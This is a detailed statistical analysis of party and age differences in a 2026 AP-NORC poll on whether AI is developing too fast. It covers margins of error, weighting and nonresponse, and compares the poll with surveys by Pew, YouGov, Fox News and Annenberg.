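# Party and Age Differences in the October 2026 AP-NORC Poll on the Pace of AI

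## What did the poll ask, and what did it find?

In the October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of US adults said that artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, and published the AI results on October 8, just under four weeks before the midterm elections. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast (76% to 54%), and adults under 30 were more likely to say so than adults aged 60 and over (70% to 60%, according to one newspaper). The speed of AI was already a political dispute, since leaders of AI companies had called for a slowdown that month and President Donald Trump opposed one.

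A pace question is a survey question about whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. The party gap is the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. The age gap is the percentage of the youngest adults giving an answer minus the percentage of the oldest. For "too fast", the party gap is 22 points and the age gap is 10 points.

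### How AP-NORC ran the survey

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and NORC, a nonpartisan research institute at the University of Chicago, jointly run the center and paid for this survey. The center posted a short release of the AI findings, and AP reporters wrote a news story from the same data.

The respondents came from AmeriSpeak, NORC's probability-based panel, a standing group of people whom NORC recruited by random selection and can survey repeatedly. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), written for the July wave of the same poll series, explains the recruitment. NORC draws households at random from a national list that covers about 97% of the household population, so every household on the list has a known chance of selection. The list misses some people, such as those whose only address is a post office box. NORC contacts the selected households by mail, email and telephone,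 and in person. For each survey, it randomly selects panel members, who answer online or by phone, in English or Spanish, for a small payment.

Most people who are randomly selected for the poll do not take part. In July about 25% of the households that NORC approached joined the panel, and about 30% of the members it invited finished the survey, for an overall response rate of 7.4%. To make up for the missing people, AP-NORC weights the answers, counting some respondents more heavily than others until the sample matches the adult population on age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and 2024 presidential vote. Weighting can only correct for differences linked to those traits. In July 1,112 of the 1,165 respondents answered online, and if people who are uneasy about technology also tend to avoid online surveys, a poll like this one would understate worry about AI. Nobody has shown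 that this happened here, but it is a more natural concern for a poll about AI than for polls on most other subjects.

The September poll used the same panel and the same mix of online and telephone interviews, with nearly twice as many people. The center's release, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), gives a margin of sampling error of 2.9 percentage points for the full sample. This margin allows for chance in whom the pollster interviewed. At 95% confidence, it gives a range of about 61% to 67% around the 64% figure.

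Many other polls about AI draw on opt-in panels, whose members signed up themselves. The pollster selects among these volunteers and weights them to resemble the population. YouGov, which polls for CBS News, works this way. For a May 2026 survey on AI, CBS News (2026) describes weighting 2,064 adults by gender, age, race, education and 2024 vote, which is close to AP-NORC's own list. But nobody knows the chance that a given American would end up in an opt-in panel, so how well it represents the country depends entirely on the selection and weighting. A probability-based panel starts with known chances of selection, then loses some of that advantage when people decline to take part. With a response rate of 7.4%, it loses a good deal of it, but starting with a random sample is still better.

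The stated margins are a poor guide to which poll is more precise. HarrisX (2026), a polling firm that recruits mostly through existing respondent panels, gives a margin of 1.93 points for 2,569 adults. This is the textbook margin for a pure random sample of that size, with no adjustment for weighting. The same formula would give about 2.1 points for AP-NORC's 2,140 interviews. AP-NORC states 2.9 because its figure accounts for the precision lost through weighting.

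### The pace question

AP-NORC's release and AP's news story describe the question slightly differently. In the release, Labow writes of adults who believe that "AI technology in the U.S." is developing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, the AP story (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), mentions only AI, and puts the three answers in quotation marks: "too fast", "about right" and "too slow". Respondents were most likely asked about development in the United States and given those three answers to choose from. The mention of the country could matter a little, because a person who thinks the whole world is rushing into AI might still want American companies to keep up with Chinese ones.

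Of all adults, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". These add up to 99%, so almost no one is recorded as having no opinion, probably because AP-NORC did not offer that option. In the center's July 2026 survey, two questions told respondents that they could say they did not know enough. On the conduct of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, 10% said so, and on what to do about the war with Iran, 24% did (AP-NORC, 2026). Some of the 64% may therefore not hold their view of AI strongly, and fewer people will tend to say "too fast" in a poll that offers an "unsure" answer, even if opinion is the same.

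A question's position in the interview can also affect answers. In March 2026, 41% of adults told AP-NORC they were extremely or very concerned about being able to afford groceries. In April, the center moved the question to another place in the survey, and the figure was 24%. By July it was back at 41%. AP-NORC warns that the move makes it difficult to separate a real change in outlook from an effect of question order. The 17-point drop is nearly as large as the party gap on AI, but Democrats and Republicans answered the pace question in the same survey, so wording and position are unlikely to explain much of the difference between them. Wording and position are a bigger concern for the 64% figure, especially when it is compared with another pollster's result.

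The question is about the pace of AI, not worry about AI in general. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in Albuquerque, told Ortutay and Sanders that she expects people to overuse AI, and that it could make them lazy and weaken personal connections. But she also said, "the speed doesn't really bother me," so she would presumably not count among the 64%. Separate survey questions covered other AI issues, including what the government's priorities should be and which party people trust to handle AI.

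### Who counts as a Democrat or a Republican

In this poll, party means what people call themselves, regardless of how they are registered or last voted. In the center's July questionnaire, interviewers first ask, "Do you consider yourself a Democrat, a Republican, an Independent or none of these?" They then ask people who name a party whether they are strong or not so strong supporters. They ask everyone else, including people who skip the first question, whether they lean more toward the Democrats or the Republicans.

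Leaners are people who decline a party label at first but then pick a side. Pollsters differ on how to classify them, and AP-NORC counts them with the parties. In the September results, AP-NORC (2026) labels the groups "Democrat, including leaners" and "Republican, including leaners". The 76% and 54% figures therefore almost certainly include leaners, although the release mentions only Democrats and Republicans.

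In July AP-NORC found that 28% of adults called themselves Democrats and another 9% leaned Democratic, making 37% in total. Another 26% called themselves Republicans and 10% leaned Republican, making 36%. The remaining 27% leaned toward neither party. Without the follow-up question about leaning, 46% of adults would have been counted outside the parties. Leaners, who made up about a quarter of each party's total, tend to be less attached to the party than people who name it straight away, so a pollster who leaves them out will often find the parties further apart. Comparing party gaps between polls therefore requires first checking who is in each group.

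The September sample had a much larger share of Democrats than the country does. AP-NORC interviewed 1,066 Democrats, 669 Republicans and 405 people who leaned toward neither party, so half of the raw sample was Democratic. Weighting corrects most of this imbalance. The July sample had a similar tilt, and weighting reduced the Democratic share from 45% to 37%.

The release does not give a figure for people outside both parties, but it can be roughly estimated. If the parties' shares of the population in September were about the same as in July, around six in ten unaffiliated people must have said "too fast" for the total to reach 64%. That would place them between the parties, somewhat nearer to the Republicans. On the same assumptions, leaving the raw party mix uncorrected would have raised the total only to about 66%, so the surplus of Democratic interviews does not explain why a majority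 said "too fast".

### Where the age figures come from

The party figures come directly from the center, in Labow's release. The age figures are less well sourced. The release gives no results by age. Ortutay and Sanders report, in a passage about the speed of AI, that people under 30 express higher levels of concern than people 60 or older, but they give no percentages. The 70% and 60% figures come from a report in *The Epoch Times*, a US newspaper.

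| Group | Said "too fast" | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 64% | Labow |
| Democrats, including leaners | 76% | Labow |
| Republicans, including leaners | 54% | Labow |
| Adults under 30 | 70% | *The Epoch Times* |
| Adults 60 and over | 60% | *The Epoch Times* |

So AP confirms the direction of the age gap, but its size depends on whether the newspaper copied two numbers correctly. Those numbers are consistent with the rest of the poll. In July, adults under 30 were 20% of the weighted sample and those 60 and over were 32%. If the shares were similar in September, about 65% of those aged 30 to 59 would have to say "too fast" to produce the overall 64%. That falls between the figures for the youngest and oldest groups, as expected if concern declines steadily with age. This is weak support, because other pairs of numbers would also pass the test, but a sizable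 error in the newspaper's figures would probably have produced an implausible result for the middle group.

### Majorities of different sizes

More than half of each of the four groups said "too fast", so the party and age gaps are differences in the size of a majority. The Republican majority is uncertain because the margin of sampling error for Republicans is 4.7 points, which means their true figure could be as low as 49%. Ortutay and Sanders sensibly write that "about half" of Republicans share the worry. The Democratic majority is clear even with a margin of 4.3 points.

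At least roughly half of the 46% of Republicans who did not say "too fast" must have said that the pace of AI is about right or skipped the question. Only 8% of all adults said "too slow". Even if all of them were Republicans, they would make up about 22% of Republicans, assuming a party share like July's. The real proportion who said "about right" or skipped the question is almost certainly higher than half, because some Democrats and unaffiliated people will also have said "too slow". The parties disagree mostly about whether AI's current pace is excessive or acceptable, and few people in either party want it to move faster.

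## Are the gaps larger than chance, and does one explain the other?

The 22-point party gap is far too large to be due to sampling chance. The 10-point age gap is probably not due to chance either, but it only narrowly passes the usual test of statistical significance. Young adults lean more Democratic than older adults, so party could explain some of the age gap, about 2 of the 10 points by a rough calculation.

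### Why subgroups have larger margins

The margin of sampling error on a percentage depends on how many people answered. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p give a certain answer, the margin at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Pollsters usually quote the margin of error for p = 50%, where it is largest, which simplifies the formula to 0.98/√n. A group a quarter the size of the full sample therefore has twice the margin. The margins for Republicans and for people under 30 are larger than the 2.9 points for all adults.

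Weighting increases the margin of error further. When some respondents count for more than others, the result depends more on those people and varies more from one sample to the next. The effective sample size is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. A common approximation is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 50 people have a weight of 1 and another 50 have a weight of 3, the effective sample size is 80. The ratio of actual to effective sample size, called the design effect, is then 100/80, or 1.25.

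Anyone can calculate the effective sample size from a published margin of error. For a margin of 2.9 points, it is (0.98/0.029)², or about 1,140, a little over half of the 2,140 interviews. The method can be checked against an AI survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, which reports 1,320 adults, a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points. With that sample size and design effect, the formula gives a margin of 3.49 points.

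Extra interviews sometimes add very little precision. In June 2026, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 3,040 adults, about a third of them Jewish, because it wanted enough Jewish respondents to analyze separately. It then weighted their answers down to match Jewish adults' small share of the population. The margin of error was 2.8 points, which implies an effective sample of about 1,225. The June poll had 900 more interviews than the September poll, but its effective sample was only about 80 larger.

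For September, AP-NORC gives a separate margin for each party group but none for age groups, so the last two rows below are estimates.

| Group | Interviews | Margin (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2,140 | 2.9 | 1,140 |
| Democrats | 1,066 | 4.3 | 520 |
| Republicans | 669 | 4.7 | 435 |
| Neither party | 405 | 6.6 | 220 |
| Under 30 | not given | about 6.5 | about 230 |
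| 60 and over | not given | about 5.1 | about 365 |

The center interviewed almost 400 more Democrats than Republicans, but the Democrats' effective sample is only about 85 larger, presumably because their weights were more uneven.

### The party gap

A difference between two groups contains chance error from both of them. Its margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' percentages, written as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are their effective sample sizes. With 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying "too fast", the margin of error on the party gap is 6.0 points. A shortcut using only the published margins, √(4.3² + 4.7²), gives 6.4 points, which is slightly too large because those margins assume a 50% result.

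The true party gap is therefore probably between 16 and 28 points. If Democrats and Republicans held the same view, chance would produce a 22-point gap less than once in a billion polls. The gap would have been clear even in a much smaller survey. AP-NORC's July poll, with 1,165 interviews, had margins of error of 5.4 points for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans, or about 8 points for the difference between them.

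The exact size of the party gap is less certain than its existence. A 17-point gap in another pollster's survey would be compatible with this result, and the difference would not be evidence that opinion had changed.

### The age gap

The age groups' effective sample sizes have to be estimated from their shares of the population. In July, people under 30 were 20% of the weighted sample and those 60 and over were 32%, according to AP-NORC (2026). If the September effective sample divides the same way, it contains about 230 people under 30 and 365 people 60 and over. The margin of error on the 10-point age gap is then 7.8 points, so the true gap is probably between 2 and 18 points. The June poll had a smaller share of people 60 and over (28%), partly because the center weighted it to earlier census figures, but using the June shares changes the margin by only about a tenth of a point.

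If young and old people held the same view, chance would produce a gap of at least 10 points in either direction a little over 1% of the time. That is good evidence of an age gap, but much weaker than the evidence for the party gap.

The ranges for the two age groups overlap slightly, with the young at about 64% to 76% and the old at about 55% to 65%. This overlap does not by itself mean that the difference could be pure chance, because a single poll is unlikely to put the young figure much too high and the old figure much too low. The formula for the margin of error of a difference takes this into account.

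The number of young respondents is the main unknown. For AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), the center interviewed extra people under 30. The 386 young respondents had a margin of 6.6 points, which implies an effective sample of about 220 and a design effect of 1.75. With the same design effect, the September 2026 estimate of an effective sample of 230 requires about 400 young respondents, or 19% of the interviews. If only 15% of the interviews were with people under 30, the margin on the age gap rises to 8.3 points. The gap would fall within its margin only if the center interviewed fewer than about 190 young people, or 9% of the sample, which seems unlikely.

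Still, the result depended on an unusually large poll. In a survey the size of July's, the margin of error on the age gap would have been about 10 points, so the same percentages would not have shown whether the gap was larger than chance.

### How much of the age gap comes from party?

If more young adults were Democrats, they would be more likely than older adults to say "too fast" even if age itself made no difference and 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans of every age gave that answer. Applying these national party figures to the party mix of each age group shows how much more likely.

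The center's results give party shares for all adults but not by age, so the calculation needs an assumed mix. Take 48% Democratic, 30% Republican and 22% unaffiliated for the young, and 42%, 46% and 12% for the old. For unaffiliated people, use 60%, which is roughly what the poll's overall result implies. Then:

- Young: 0.48 × 76 + 0.30 × 54 + 0.22 × 60 = 65.9%
- Old: 0.42 × 76 + 0.46 × 54 + 0.12 × 60 = 64.0%

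Party mix produces a gap of about 2 points, compared with the 10 reported.

This answer does not depend much on the assumed mix. With these party figures, raising the Democratic lead in an age group by 10 points raises its "too fast" figure by only 1.1 points, and raising the unaffiliated share by 10 points lowers it by half a point. The assumed mix probably has too few unaffiliated people, since they were 27% of all adults in July. If 35% of the young and 18% of the old were unaffiliated, with similar party leads, the part of the age gap due to party would shrink to about 1.5 points. Even if the mix were much more lopsided, with Democrats ahead 60% to 20% among the young and Republicans ahead 50% to 38% among the old, party would account for only about 5 points. For party to account for all 10, the Democratic lead would have to be about 90 points larger among the young than among the old.

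Party mix explains little of the reported 10-point age gap. The remaining gap is about 8 points, with a margin of error of about 8 points. It is quite possible that the true age gap is much smaller than 10 points and that party accounts for a large part of it.

Age explains even less of the party gap. Under the first assumed mix, Democrats are somewhat younger than Republicans, which would produce a party gap of less than 1 point. Whatever the actual mix, a 10-point age gap could produce a party gap of at most 10 points, even if every Democrat were under 30 and every Republican were 60 or over.

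The calculation assumes that people in the same party answer alike at every age, apart from the remaining age difference, and it cannot show where that difference lies. Young people in every political group might be about 8 points more worried than their elders. Or the age difference might exist only among Republicans, in which case it would have to be around 20 points there, and younger Republicans would be close to the Democrats' position.

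A table of age by party would help separate the age gap from the party gap, although the groups would be small. The effective sample of Republicans under 30 would be about 70, and a comparison with Republicans aged 60 and over would have a margin of error of about 14 points. That would be enough to detect a 20-point difference but not an 8-point one.

A regression on the individual answers would make better use of the data by combining all the political groups to estimate the age gap among people of the same party. It could also adjust for sex, race and education. The estimate would still have a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so it might not show whether there is an age gap that party doesn't explain. The release Labow published on October 8 listed public data files but did not link to them.

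### Errors that the margins leave out

All these margins reflect only the role of chance in who was selected. AP-NORC warns that sampling error is only one of many potential sources of error.

Nonresponse could matter more. The poll's response rate was 7.4%, so about 93% of the people selected did not answer. The error in a group's figure is that missing share multiplied by the difference between those who answered and those who did not, so it is nearly as large as the difference itself. Weighting removes some of this error. For nonresponse to have created the whole party gap, the missing Democrats would have to be about 12 points less likely to say "too fast" than the Democrats who answered, and the missing Republicans 12 points more likely than the Republicans who answered, even after weighting for education, age and past vote. It is hard to see why they would be. Errors of 5 or 6 points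 in opposite directions would be enough to create the age gap.

Part of that could plausibly happen if online interviewing misses people who are wary of technology, because it may miss more older people than younger ones. The figure for people aged 60 and over would then be too low and the age gap too large. Correcting an error of just 3 points would reduce the gap to 7 points, which is within its margin of error.

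Careless answers could have the opposite effect. In July the center removed 83 interviews because respondents had skipped at least half the questions, rushed, or given the same answer to every item in the grids. If some careless respondents remain and more of them are young, the 70% figure is too low, because someone picking at random among three answers says "too fast" only a third of the time. If 5% of young respondents answered at random, the figure would be about 2 points too low.

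The answer options also matter. AP-NORC's respondents apparently had no "not sure" option. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 16% chose that option when it was available in February. Suppose that 16% of every group in the AP-NORC poll was unsure but had to pick an answer. Even if all the unsure Democrats picked "too fast" and none of the unsure Republicans did, a party gap of about 7 points would remain among people with a real opinion. The same extreme split between young and old would reverse the age gap.

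Different groups seem to react differently to the wording. In a poll of May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats, 69% of independents and 68% of Republicans said "too fast". The three answers added up to 100% of all adults, so few if any were recorded as unsure. About three weeks later, YouGov (2026) asked a similar question, and 71% of Democrats, 59% of independents and 66% of Republicans said "too fast". About a fifth of independents, and fewer than a tenth of each party, chose neither "too fast" nor "about right". Almost nobody said "too slowly", so most of those people were probably unsure. The gap between Democrats and Republicans went from 9 points to 5, a change small enough to be chance, but the example shows that an "unsure" option can draw more people from some groups than from others.

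Finally, somebody chose to report party and age. A poll can also be split by sex, race, education, income, region and more, and each comparison has a 5% chance of passing the usual significance test when there is no real difference. With ten independent comparisons, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, from Fox News, highlights differences by sex, race, age and party on a similar question in a poll of registered voters. Ortutay and Sanders mention only party and age, and do not say what else they compared. A simple correction for four comparisons lowers the threshold from 5% to 1.25%, which is about the same as the age gap's p-value of a little over 1%. The correction makes no practical difference to the party gap. It may be too strict for age, since the youngest and oldest adults are an obvious pair to compare.

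Selective reporting also exaggerates the size of small gaps. If the true age gap is 5 points, about one poll in four of this size would find a gap large enough to pass the test, and the gaps in those polls would average about 10 points. So the 10-point figure is more likely to be too high than too low. In YouGov's May poll, under-30s were less likely than adults as a whole to say "too fast" (64% against 71%), which is another reason to doubt the figure.

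## Is the party gap new, and is it growing?

The party gap is new. In 2023 Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were, and Democrats didn't catch up until mid-2025. In 2026 Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too fast" in each of five polls from three pollsters. The gap probably grew during 2026, mostly because fewer Republicans said "too fast", but the evidence is a handful of polls that asked different questions.

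### Concern about AI since 2021

The longest polling record tracks concern about AI rather than views on its pace. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) varies which of the first two answers comes first so that the order doesn't favor either. Pew surveys its American Trends Panel, which it recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Like AP-NORC, Pew counts people who lean toward a party as part of that party.

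*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 31% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025. Among Republicans, the share was 50% in June 2025, down 9 points from 2023, which implies a 2023 figure of about 59%.

If each party made up half the public, the 37% national total for 2021 implies a Republican figure of roughly 43%. The same arithmetic gives 58% for 2023 and 49% for 2025, each within a point of the actual Republican figure.

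| Pew survey | All adults more concerned | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 43% | about −12 |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |

Between 2021 and 2023, the period in which ChatGPT came out, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties and the gap between them hardly changed. After 2023 the national figure stayed about the same, but concern fell 9 points among Republicans and rose 5 among Democrats, so Republicans account for about two-thirds of the 14-point swing. Pew interviewed 5,023 people in June 2025, which gives each party a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points, so the swing is much larger than chance would explain. In 2024 Pew added telephone interviews to a panel that had answered entirely online, but that change would have had to push the two parties in opposite directions to produce this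 result.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) puts the June 2026 total at 52%, from 3,488 interviews, and breaks it down by age but not by party. The total rose only 2 points, which limits how large a new party gap could be. If Republicans stayed at 50%, Democrats would be at about 54%. A gap as large as AP-NORC's would require about 63% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans, so the Republican share would have to fall another 9 points in a single year.

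The parties had already switched positions on trusting the government to regulate AI before the October 2026 poll. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats told Pew that they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to a similar question across two years. In 2024, under President Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI. By February 2026, the figures were 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats. Much of this reversal is presumably due to the change of president.

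Their question about AI companies is a better guide, since the companies had not changed hands. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026 the figures were 53% and 65%, a 12-point gap. The same pollster asked the same question on the same panel both times. Here the two parties contributed about equally to the change.

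Democrats were also slightly more likely than Republicans to expect harm from AI in 2025. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from EPIC, an energy policy institute at the University of Chicago, reports that 38% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans thought AI would do more to hurt than help the US economy. On whether AI would do more to hurt than help them personally, the figures were 30% and 23%. So the parties were about level on Pew's concern question in mid-2025, but Democrats had probably already passed Republicans on some other questions.

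### The pace polls

Fox News asked about pace in two ways within about six weeks. In December 2025 it asked registered voters to choose between developing AI carefully, to manage the risks, and advancing it rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China. Balara (2025) reports for Fox that 8 in 10 chose the careful approach, with Democrats more likely to do so than Republicans. In January 2026 Fox offered the three usual answers. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) gives the results as 59% too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly.

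It is unlikely that a fifth of voters changed their minds between December and January. A person can want AI companies to be careful and also think the current pace is fine, and the December question counted that person as favoring caution. Democrats were again more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" in January, but the Fox News report gives no percentages by party. Fox News drew its 1,005 respondents at random from a national voter file. Interviewers reached 751 by phone, and the other 254 answered online after getting a text message.

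In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults its own question about the pace of AI. Gottfried and colleagues discuss party differences on confidence in government and companies, but give the pace result only for the whole public. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed adults on AI in the spring and summer of 2026 but did not ask about pace.

That leaves YouGov, which asked the question in polls for *The Economist* in early May, late May and late July. The July poll surveyed 1,559 adult citizens from YouGov's opt-in panel (YouGov, 2026). YouGov weighted respondents by the usual demographic traits, as well as voter registration, past votes and the party they named around the time of the 2024 election. Unlike AP-NORC and Pew, YouGov excludes noncitizens from its target population.

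| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No opinion recorded | Too fast, among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January 23–26 | 59% | 33% | 6% | 2% | 60% |
| Pew, February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 63% | 24% | 2% | 11% | 71% |
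| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 65% |

Party results are available for four of these polls. AP-NORC's figure for people outside the parties is the rough estimate from its overall result.

| Poll (2026) | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, May 9–11 | 77% | 69% | 68% | 9 |
| YouGov, May 29–June 1 | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 |
| YouGov, July 25–27 | 68% | 65% | 56% | 12 |
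| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | 76% | about 60% | 54% | 22 |

### Why the polls are hard to compare

The "not sure" option makes the national figures look more alike than they are. In the Pew, AP-NORC and July YouGov polls, 63% or 64% of people said "too fast". But among people who gave an opinion, the figure is 75% for Pew and 65% for AP-NORC.

Letting people say they are unsure also distorts the party gap. Between YouGov's two May polls, the gap seemed to shrink from 9 points to 5. In the late May poll, 20% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said the pace was about right. Among only those who chose "too fast" or "about right", 78% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said "too fast", an 8-point gap. Both figures are within 2 points of those from early May, so opinion in the two parties probably did not change in those three weeks. More Democrats than Republicans said they were unsure, which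 lowered the Democratic "too fast" figure more than the Republican one.

Question wording may matter more. When people without an opinion are excluded, the six polls fall into two groups. In Pew's and YouGov's polls, 71% to 75% say "too fast" and only 1% or 2% of respondents say "too slow". In Fox's and AP-NORC's, 60% to 65% say "too fast" and 6% to 8% say "too slow". Fox and AP-NORC describe their questions as being about AI in the United States, while Pew and YouGov describe theirs without naming a country. Naming the country could make people think of competition with China. Requiring people to choose an answer can't explain the difference, because YouGov's early May poll also recorded no one as unsure, and only 2% said "too slow".

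This matters for the party gap because the December Fox poll found Republicans more willing to forge ahead when the stated reason was to stay ahead of countries like China. AP-NORC's national figure is about 7 points lower than YouGov's from early May. Republicans are a little over a third of the public, so if naming the country caused that drop, and only Republicans were affected, their figure would fall by about 19 points. The two polls' Republican figures differ by 14 points, so the wording could in principle explain the whole difference. I doubt that it does, because some Democrats and independents must think about China too, but nobody has tested both versions in one survey.

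The type of panel seems to make less difference, at least to the national figure. Pew's probability-based panel and YouGov's opt-in panel give very similar results when unsure respondents are excluded. But Pew has not reported a party gap to compare with YouGov's, so the Republicans or Democrats who volunteer for online surveys may still differ from others in their party.

YouGov seems to count most people who lean toward a party as independents. It weights its sample to be 31% Democratic and 33% Republican, which leaves 36% outside the parties, compared with 27% in AP-NORC's July poll. If nothing else differed, that should make YouGov's party gaps larger than AP-NORC's, but they are smaller. The treatment of leaners therefore doesn't explain why AP-NORC's gap is so large.

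The party gap in a survey can change considerably depending on how the pollster sorts the same respondents into party groups. The Annenberg Public Policy Center published its spring 2026 survey twice, with slightly different party groups. In the first version, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated May 7, 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative impact on the country. In the August version, the figures were 45% and 38%, so the gap fell from 12 points to 7.

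### Did the gap grow during 2026?

The clearest comparison is between YouGov's polls of late May and late July. Both reports use the phrase "advancing too quickly", and 11% or 12% of respondents gave no opinion in each poll, so YouGov most likely asked the same question. The share saying AI is advancing too quickly fell from 71% to 68% among Democrats and from 66% to 56% among Republicans, which widened the party gap from 5 points to 12.

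YouGov's margin of error of 3.3 points for the July poll implies an effective sample size of about 880, or under 300 for each party. If the late May poll was about as precise, the 7-point increase in the gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it could easily be chance. The 10-point fall among Republicans has a margin of about 8 points, so it is statistically significant by the usual standard, although it is one of several changes that someone could have picked out. The Democrats' 3-point fall is not statistically significant.

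AP-NORC's poll continues the pattern two months later, with Republicans at 54%. Its party gap is 22 points, compared with YouGov's 12, but that 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 10 points, so chance could just about explain it, even before allowing for differences in wording. AP-NORC's own data can't show whether the gap is growing either, since Labow reports no earlier result for the same question.

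One way to avoid the "not sure" problem is to compare AP-NORC only with YouGov's early May poll, since neither seems to have offered that answer. Between May and September, the share saying "too fast" went from 77% to 76% among Democrats and from 68% to 54% among Republicans. Here too, the gap grew entirely because the Republican share fell. If AP-NORC's wording lowers "too fast" responses in every group, Democratic worry may have risen a little, and Republican worry may have fallen by less than 14 points.

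The Annenberg surveys point the other way. Their big advantage is that 1,241 of the 1,320 people interviewed in June and July had also taken part in February and March. The August version of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives party results from both waves for three questions that ask for opinions about AI:

| Annenberg question | Democrats, spring → summer | Republicans, spring → summer | Party gap |
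|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | 24 → 22 |
| Oppose new data centers in their area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | 18 → 15 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | 7 → 5 |

None of the gaps grew. Republican opposition to local data centers rose 15 points in four months, which is hard to reconcile with Republicans becoming less worried about AI in general. These questions were not about the pace of AI, and the second wave ended on July 19, just before YouGov's July poll. Still, the results make it unlikely that the parties were moving steadily apart on everything to do with AI through the first half of the year. If the gap on pace grew, it probably did so from midsummer on, and the dispute over a slowdown that began in September may have added to it.

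Some of the apparent change could also come from people leaving the party. If people who think AI is moving too fast stop calling themselves Republicans, the party's "too fast" figure falls even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. But the effect is small. If a tenth of Republicans had left between late May and late July, and all of them thought AI was moving too fast, the Republican figure would have fallen from 66% to 62%. Nothing suggests that so many left.

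My best guess is that the gap widened in the second half of 2026, from under 10 points to between 12 and 20, mostly because Republicans' views shifted. I wouldn't rely much on the exact numbers. Repeating AP-NORC's question would give better evidence than asking another pollster's version of it.

### How serious are the risks?

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, a week before AP-NORC's interviews, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two polls' party gaps measure different things, so YouGov's 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans does not confirm AP-NORC's 22-point gap.

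YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI are, while AP-NORC asked how fast it is developing. Someone may think AI is very dangerous but that developers are taking it slowly enough, or may see no great danger but still want more time for workers to adjust. In both parties, the share who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast is 23 to 25 points higher than the share who told YouGov the risks are very serious, so many people evidently think AI is developing too fast without thinking its risks are very serious.

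The figure also counts only people who chose "very serious", so it measures how strongly people feel. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans said AI was at least somewhat risky for society. The parties largely agree that there is a risk but disagree about how big it is, so a poll will find a large gap only if it counts just the most worried people.

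The party gap also varied by question in YouGov's early May poll, where the same people answered every question. It was 9 points on pace, 13 points on pessimism about AI's long-term effects (59% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans), and 17 points on whether AI's economic gains are "very unlikely" to benefit everyone (48% and 31%). YouGov could have reported a gap nearly twice as large by emphasizing a different question. The September result is good evidence that the most worried Americans are now disproportionately Democrats, but it can't be used as another data point in the pace series.

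### Which party do independents resemble?

Independents have not been consistently closer to either party on the pace of AI. In early May, 69% of them said "too fast", close to the Republicans' 68%. In late May their share fell below both parties', at 59%, but only because so many independents gave no opinion. Among those who said either "too fast" or "about right", 76% of independents said "too fast", closer to the Democrats' 78% than to the Republicans' 70%. In July they were again closer to the Democrats. AP-NORC's unaffiliated group is closer to the Republicans, but it excludes people who lean toward a party, so it is smaller and probably less political than YouGov's independents.

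Independents side with Democrats more consistently on general attitudes to AI. Fox News (2026) found in April that 64% of independents had an unfavorable view of AI, compared with 61% of Democrats. CBS News found in May that independents shared the Democrats' doubt that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans were divided. In YouGov's September poll, the share of independents who saw "very serious" risks was 8 points lower than among Democrats and 16 points higher than among Republicans.

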